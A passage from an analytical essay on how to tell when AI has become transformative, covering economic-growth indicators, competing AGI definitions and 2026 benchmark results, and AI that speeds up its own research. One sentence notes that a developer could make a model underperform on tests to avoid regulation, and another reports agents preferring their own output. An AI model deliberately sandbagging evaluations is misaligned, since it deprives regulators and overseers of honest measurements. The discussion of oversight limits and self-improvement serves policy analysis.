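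| Productivity growth accelerates | No: it averaged 1.3 per cent a year from 1949 and drifted down slightly | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes, still rising |
| Capital goods become cheaper relative to wages, and ever faster | No: the annual fall slowed from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent after 2000 | Not tracked |
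| The capital stock grows much faster than output | No, it grew more slowly | Left out as ambiguous |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes for software and research, no for computers | Yes, rising or recovering on three measures |
| Wages grow faster | No, growth slowed after 2000 | Not tracked |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future and concluded that the Singularity was about a century away or more.

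The Stanford team left out the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. It might rise if machines multiplied before they raised output much, then fall if each machine later produced far more. The team also left out two tests that were new in 2021 because regular and reliable estimates are hard to get. One measures how easily capital replaces labour, and the other measures how much productivity growth is missing from the official accounts. The tests of wages and capital prices use series from US statistical agencies, so anyone could rerun them.

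Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus was therefore testing for the gradual replacement of labour by machines, and his tests could easily miss AI that suddenly began to speed up its own development.

The Stanford team added measures of their own, such as interest rates and electricity generation, to make twelve indicators. They rate two as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and see no decisive evidence overall. The team compares each indicator with its level in 2010, allows for its usual fluctuations, and calls the evidence strong if the latest value falls in the top 5 per cent of the range they would expect. A decades-long trend can therefore be rated strong without any recent acceleration. This happened with both strong indicators, capital's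 share of income and the share of software and research in business capital.

One of the neutral indicators, the share of spending on electronics that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, may be more informative. The team calculates it by tracing a dollar spent on electronics back through the supply chain. The owners' share would be 100 per cent if machines could build more machines without human labour, but it is flat or falling slightly.

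### The American economy in late 2026

The US economy is growing quickly, but nowhere near 20 or 30 per cent a year. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) attributed an upward revision of the growth estimate to consumer spending and business investment in AI. According to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

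Labour's share of income looks more unusual. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The International Business Times (2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Nordhaus's model predicts a falling labour share, but the decline started long before chatbots existed. Nordhaus would not attribute it to computing without further research, since some economists blamed housing or measurement errors.

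Some of the growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Spending on data-centre construction counts towards GDP straight away, even if nobody ever benefits from the models. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) reports that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. But most data-centre spending goes on imports, which do not add to US output. Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) estimates that data-centre building has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent together with the stock market boom. Wachter and Wachter add that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their investment. The spending is much better evidence of what the firms' managers expect from AI than of what AI has achieved.

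Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for productivity in *Is Software Eating the World*. US productivity growth picked up after 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI cannot be the whole cause. Industries that produce software make up only about 6 per cent of the economy outside farming but account for more than 40 per cent of the improvement in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

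Official statistics make the two effects hard to separate. If a hospital buys a server, statisticians record an investment by the hospital. If it rents AI through the cloud, they record a running cost, and the profit appears in the software industry even though the hospital uses the AI. A few frontier companies also dominate the totals, so a rise in AI capital's share of income may reflect what happens inside those companies and be weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

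Economists disagree about whether using AI has raised productivity yet. In February 2026, Fortune quoted Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who inferred a large contribution from AI because output in information and communication industries had risen while employment fell. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* suggests instead that firms were shedding workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021 for a rebound that was slow to come, which raises output per worker without any new technology. Later productivity figures support the CSIS explanation. So does the limited use of generative AI, which The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts at 5.7 per cent of working hours in mid-2025.

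Wrongly concluding that AI is raising productivity would harm public finances. In February the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, began to assume that AI will raise output per worker. If it does not, tax revenue will fall short of the office's projections.

### Young workers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that employment has differed only modestly between occupations more and less exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has diverged between the most and least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

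In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Head Topics (2026), reporting these results in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown.

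In the Stanford data, employment trends are correlated with how much people in an occupation use AI to automate work, but not with how much they use it to assist them. This supports the AI explanation, because a general slowdown would not obviously produce that pattern. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls such early findings weak signals. Workers aged 22 to 25 also made up only 7.4 per cent of employment in the Stanford sample, so even a 19 per cent loss across the whole age group would amount to about 1.4 per cent of jobs, whereas Karnofsky's longer definition refers to most jobs.

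Losing a whole occupation to a machine would not be new either. Nineteenth-century employers valued "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once, until adding machines replaced them.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones argues that such capable AI has changed the economy so little because most production consists of many different steps, and the weakest one limits the rest. Economists call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones points out that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the early 1970s on their desks, but are not 100 million times more productive.

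Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 80 hours of the work instantly. The other 20 hours remain, so the project goes five times as fast, and improving AI's performance on the work it already does can't speed it up further. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − *s*). When *s* is 99 per cent, the limit is a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

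Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so with σ at one half, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti attribute about a third of GDP to cognitive labour. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, automating all of it would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

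The result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, automating the same third would more than triple GDP. The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks constant, as if the people whose work AI took over did no other work. If they moved into the remaining tasks, the gain would be larger.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate how growth might change as automation helps people find new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. In their slower scenario, machines improve as quickly as they have across American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, and growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. All these numbers depend on a history of automation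 that they compiled by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call "heroic".

The slower scenario shows a problem with using growth as a test. Jones and Tonetti run it under different assumptions about the distant future. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes, but if people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which people improve, half a per cent a year. The paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so even perfect growth statistics could not show during that time which future the economy was heading for.

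Others think the obstacles will be overcome much sooner. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives weak links as the main reason economists' forecasts differ so much from those of AI researchers. A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), supports this explanation. It found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. Better benchmark scores are therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

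### How well the criterion works

Economic change is slow to appear in the statistics. In her Gulf Times column *Measuring AI's Economic Impact*, the economist Diane Coyle calls GDP growth at best a lagging indicator of structural change. Measured productivity may even fall at first, because firms spend money on reorganising, as factories did for electric motors, and official accounts do not treat most of that spending as investment. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* cites this pattern, the "productivity J-curve", as a reason for caution about recent figures.

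Real interest rates might give earlier warning, because they should rise before growth does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would have to offer them more. The Stanford team counts current US rates as mild evidence of transformation, but heavy government borrowing can also raise rates.

GDP also leaves out most of the value of free services, because statisticians use market prices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they pay for it, or a little over half a per cent of GDP. Nordhaus considered the same objection for earlier digital products and thought it minor. Businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology, and any benefit to them should appear in the output of their own industries. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. He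 calculated that if statisticians understated progress in these products by 10 per cent a year, they would understate productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points. He seems to have misplaced a decimal point, since 10 per cent of 2.5 per cent is 0.25 per cent. Understating growth by 0.25 percentage points matters when productivity grows by 1.3 per cent a year, but it could not hide growth of 20 per cent.

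Health is a bigger omission. Taylor suggests that AI-based research might give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, which could be worth more to them than any increase in income.

Economic growth is a particularly poor warning of danger. Nuclear weapons transformed international relations without changing the growth rate, so a growth test would have classed them as ordinary. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward. AI has to strengthen nearly every link before the economy grows much faster, but an attacker can do damage by breaking one. Someone with a model that was superhuman at software engineering could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory while growth was still 2 per cent.

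Defenders of the criterion can reply that effects are what matter for policy. Karnofsky wanted a definition that set aside debates about machine consciousness and included AI that changes the world through only a few abilities. Economic figures also come largely from statistical agencies, which have less reason than AI companies to overstate or understate a model's power.

This reply works well where governments can correct their mistakes. They can adjust unemployment benefits, taxes and retraining as new figures arrive, and a delay of a year or two is harmful but bearable. According to Karger and colleagues, experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The reply is much weaker for catastrophic risks. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale does cover an AI weapon that changes warfare without affecting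 growth. But officials who wait for practically irreversible change before acting will, by definition, be too late to undo it.

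## Human-level and superhuman ability as the test

Ability tests could give earlier warning than economic statistics, because developers can measure what a system can do before anyone uses it. Most such tests compare AI with people. AGI is the best-known standard, but people mean very different things by it. A LessWrong post, *four phases of agi*, traces part of the confusion to the phrase "as well or better than humans", which has no upper limit and so covers everything from advanced chatbots to systems far beyond human understanding.

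### Four definitions

Under OpenAI's 2018 Charter, AI counts as AGI only if it is highly autonomous and can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so systems that only matched humans would not qualify. The Charter does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, or whether "humans" means average workers or the best in each trade.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, object that this definition leaves out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence. It also seems to require that somebody use the system, since unused software produces no economic value. They prefer to define AGI by what a system could do, and their "Levels of AGI" grade systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people fluent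 in English. Generality is the range of tasks it can do at that standard.

A Level 1 ("Emerging") system is at most somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Level 2 ("Competent") system does at least as well as 50 per cent of skilled adults, a Level 3 ("Expert") system as well as 90 per cent, and a Level 4 ("Exceptional") system as well as 99 per cent. A Level 5 ("Superhuman") system outperforms everyone. A general system must reach a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to earn that level. Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at Level 1. They think that most older definitions of AGI fit Level 2, but that the Charter's fits Level 4. "AGI" may therefore mean a system as good as the median skilled adult to one person and a system as good as the top 1 per cent to another.

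The grid has several levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five degrees of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, includes this proposal.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It scores an AI on ten domains, worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. An AI with 100 points would be an AGI.

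GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 points and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It got no points for avoiding made-up facts, and none for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience. The standard is higher than it sounds, because full marks require mastering everything in the tests, and even a university graduate might not get them.

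Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have scored any model released in 2026. In August their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the published figures. Anyone can set and grade the tasks, but two graders may reach different totals. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to Levels of AGI, criticises existing measures for missing parts of human cognition and lacking sound comparisons with people.

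Hendrycks and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), in defining superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Level 5 is a lower bar, because a system could reach it by narrowly beating everyone at most tasks.

### Combining uneven abilities

Each definition needs a rule for combining abilities, and whether an AI meets the definition can depend on that rule. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten domain scores, which amounts to an arithmetic mean. An AI with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would therefore score 90 per cent. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero reduces the result to zero.

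| Scores in the ten domains (per cent) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in nine, 0 in one | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 in nine, 50 in one | 95 | 93 | 50 |
| 90 in all ten | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a high total score can hide a serious deficit. They compare an AI that scores 90 per cent overall but has no long-term memory to a person with amnesia, and recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

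Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. Both means belong to one family,

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and approaches the weakest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24.

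These figures also depend on the arbitrary number that Fourati substitutes for each zero. Fourati uses a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent instead of zero. Using 1 per cent would raise the mean to about 39 per cent. Fourati also points out that 24 per cent is close to the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which were about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily agree by chance.

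The other definitions have combining rules too. The Charter and the Levels of AGI both use "most", so a system could fail at a large minority of tasks and still qualify. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows very few exceptions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the ten-domain approach with a foundation in research on people, which its supporters cannot rewrite to suit themselves. But they still choose the weights, the combining rule and how to adapt human tests to machines.

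The best rule depends on the purpose. A strict rule makes sense for jobs that require many abilities together, because the weakest one limits the result, as in the O-ring theory. For misuse, the strongest ability matters most. An AI may be able to help someone break into a power company's network even if it is bad at recognising music. A regulator worried about such attacks should therefore look at the relevant ability rather than the average.

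### The uneven record of 2026

AI has now solved some mathematical problems that no person had solved. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites a Lean version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider class of functions. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof, and the public model GPT-6 Astra helped formalise and verify it.

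These results show superhuman ability in a narrow field, but a system with that ability may still perform poorly elsewhere. Some of the work also involved human guidance. The mathematician Levent Alpöge says he guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis until the model outpaced him near the end.

AI models have done less well at office work. In October the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

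In November, Hong (2026) reported in Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

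A handful of tasks from one small employer cannot represent the whole economy, and Epoch's staff may well be better than the median professional. But the results still count against any claim that AI already meets the Charter's definition, because research done on a computer should suit these models better than most jobs.

Humanity's First Exam, from Google, has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four similar ones. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and kept a family only if at least three of four people could solve its original question. Eighteen models then answered each question six times.

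The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the five averaged 85.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7, and the weakest model scored 18.6. Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

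These results do not show that people are more reliable. Individual people got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, and 12 of the 18 models did better than that on a single try, even though the selection favoured people. The human volunteers were not asked for 16 correct answers in a row, which a person with a 90.8 per cent chance on each question would manage only about 21 per cent of the time if the errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster on particular questions, which would raise that figure, but there is no human score to compare with the models' 85.8 per cent.

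People's abilities are also uneven, in roughly the opposite way. On a larger set of candidate questions, people scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76 per cent) and highest on vision (84 per cent), while the models scored highest on those tasks (98 per cent) and lowest on vision (83 per cent).

The same systems therefore get different results under these definitions. The Charter's condition looks unmet, and Bostrom's is further from being met, since research judgement surely belongs among the domains of interest. Level 2 is harder to judge. The best models probably beat the median skilled adult at many cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues say that a clear classification needs a standard set of tests, which does not yet exist. A model that still scored zero for memory storage could get at most 90 on the ten-domain scale. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business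 professor Ethan Mollick (2026) counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

### Drawing a line through gradual change

Ability grows by degrees. If an AI that matches skilled adults at 50 per cent of tasks is not an AGI, it seems odd that matching them at 50.1 per cent should make it one. But enough steps of that size lead to an AI that can do everything. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because a heap of sand always seems to remain a heap when a single grain is removed. More research will not reveal the exact point at which AI becomes AGI, so any sharp line is partly a choice.

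A chosen line can still be useful. Countries set an age of majority because banks and courts need a rule they can apply without examining each person's character, and everyone knows in advance how it applies to them. The rule is still wrong in some cases, since nobody matures overnight at eighteen and some 16-year-olds have better judgement than some 30-year-olds.

Age is a convenient measure because a birth certificate settles it and nobody can change it. Measured ability depends much more on the test setup. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments whose rules and goals the player has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 per cent. If a law set the line at 80 per cent, whether the model crossed it would depend on the software used. A developer could also train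 a model on similar questions to raise its score, or make it underperform to avoid regulation.

Whether to allow such aids is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues think that some workarounds make a model seem more general than it is, for example when it rereads a huge amount of text because it cannot form long-term memories. This view is reasonable for a science of intelligence, but for policy a workaround that succeeds matters as much as a built-in ability, because people will use the model with it.

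Several thresholds make sense for AI, just as many countries set different minimum ages for driving, voting and standing for office. Morris and colleagues want to attach tests, risks and suitable forms of human involvement to each level, much as engineers grade the automation of cars. Where to set each threshold depends on how much harm would come from failing to notice that a system has crossed it, and how much from a false alarm.

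### Moving the goalposts

AI's supporters often accuse sceptics of abandoning each test as soon as a machine passes it. The best-known case is the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Morris and colleagues say that modern language models pass some versions of it, but they reject it as a test of AGI.

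It is fair to drop a test that measured the wrong thing. Morris and colleagues argue that the Turing test often shows how easy it is to fool people, and they cite work from 1966, so the objection is much older than today's chatbots. Critics who find a flaw in a test only after a machine has passed it deserve more suspicion.

One safeguard is to write the stricter test in advance. The Alignment Forum post *Barnettian AGI* quotes definitions from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. A "long" Turing test lasts at least two hours, and in an "informed" one all the judges have expert knowledge of AI. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten varied tasks and said success at eight would be strong evidence of AGI.

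It also helps to state in advance what a pass would prove. Failing a test may rule out AGI even if passing does not establish it. The ARC Prize organisation warns that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so its designers could replace it with a harder test without changing their standard for AGI. They may need to do so soon, although ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of only 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two models from earlier in 2026.

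Supporters can also weaken the definition of AGI until current AI meets it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman's remarks as a claim about how people will later see this period, and finds no public evidence that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's Charter.

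*OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April give AGI less weight than its Charter did. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also treated AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, a test that a narrow but popular product could pass.

A writer can redefine AGI without misleading readers. Mollick says his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, so readers can see that an AI might be "almost" AGI by that definition and still fall well short of the Charter's standard.

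### Deployment, permissions and supervision

Even if everyone agreed on an AI's abilities, they would not know how it would affect society. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or diffusion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that general ability can change a whole society only if AI is also a general-purpose technology in the economists' sense.

Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by a system's potential, so one that is never released could qualify. This makes sense for early warning, but outsiders can usually test only what companies release. The model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's scores understated what the company could already do.

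Ability also does not determine what a system is allowed to act on, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Nor does it determine whether people can supervise the system, which depends partly on how easily they can check its work. Nobody could read 17 million lines of proof carefully, but a computer can verify each step, so mathematicians can accept the result without trusting Claude. No such checker exists for a research plan or a business strategy. Epoch's staff could recognise the models' weaknesses because they were better at the work, and they will find this harder if the models overtake them.

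Some of the most consequential abilities may not require AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before it, including AI that can create a pandemic virus, AI that can attack power grids, and AI that can do all of AI research by itself. A test for AGI could miss any of them, because a system might have one of these abilities and still do badly in several of the ten domains.

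## AI that speeds up its own development as the test

AI that can do AI research would matter more than most narrowly skilled systems, because it could determine how soon all the others arrive. The pace of progress now depends largely on human researchers, who take decades to grow up and train, and even a rich company can hire only so many. A company whose AI could do their work could run thousands of copies at once, and every improvement would give it better researchers for making the next one. AI might then advance too quickly for legislatures and schools, which need years to adjust.

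METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that in some economic models, automated AI research would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. A law drafted for one generation of AI models might then take effect after several newer generations had been released.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic said it had not reached that point. Companies' use of AI falls somewhere between that and a programmer asking a chatbot to fix a bug, which makes the criterion hard to apply. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* proposes not waiting for full automation, arguing that automating AI research changes the field enough to justify dedicated policies,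 however far the process goes.

### When improvement feeds on itself

Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computer chips. Better software lets the same chips do more, so each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research the AI can do in a day. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

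To double efficiency, the AI must multiply the total research by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

The table shows how much depends on *r*. It assumes that the first doubling takes six months, an invented figure.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
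|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | More than 500 years |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 but slows down when it is below 1, even though AI does all the work. The acceleration must eventually end, because no software can get unlimited performance from a fixed number of chips.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argued that *r* could well be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden then modelled the process in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, using values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of about 1.2. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than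 ten years into one. Both papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence. The range also includes values of *r* above and below 1, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

The main objection is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose research depends equally on labour and experiments, so that doubling labour alone multiplies research output by √2, an increase of about 41 per cent. The exponent in the formula then becomes 1/*r* − 1/2, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last. The same estimate of *r* can therefore imply an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much research relies on experiments.

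Supporters can reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps less if an idea has to work on a very large model before anyone can trust it, because the largest models keep growing. Pachocki's observation that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute gives the objection some support. But companies also keep adding hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year, which would ease the shortage of experiments for as long as the company could pay for it.

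### Tests of AI as a researcher

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress towards automated research. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. It estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

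Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach a working month, about 170 hours, in less than ten months.

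The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, which METR's analysis treats as precisely known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 or 62 hours.

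But progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

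Time horizons also leave out much of what researchers do. Developers can most easily use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Most of METR's tasks are of this kind, so METR added some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows a similar limit, since the three measures on which Epoch found acceleration mainly cover programming and mathematics.

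In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

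The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave both papers clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors took, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished hours early, with more than half of the model budget unspent.

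The experiment has obvious weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, whose thesis predicts that AI will take over research gradually. But the agents' own reviewers agreed that the papers were poor, and a repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures. Newer models have since come out, but when Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work in November, it found the same tendency to rely on first attempts.

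### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI can speed up a company's research without being able to do a whole research project. Anthropic publishes three measures of its own pace: how much of its AI research AI does, how its staff oversee AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. For the first measure, it has released a graph showing the share of research tasks at different levels of automation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extended the trend, which gave late 2027 as the date when AI would be more useful to a company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

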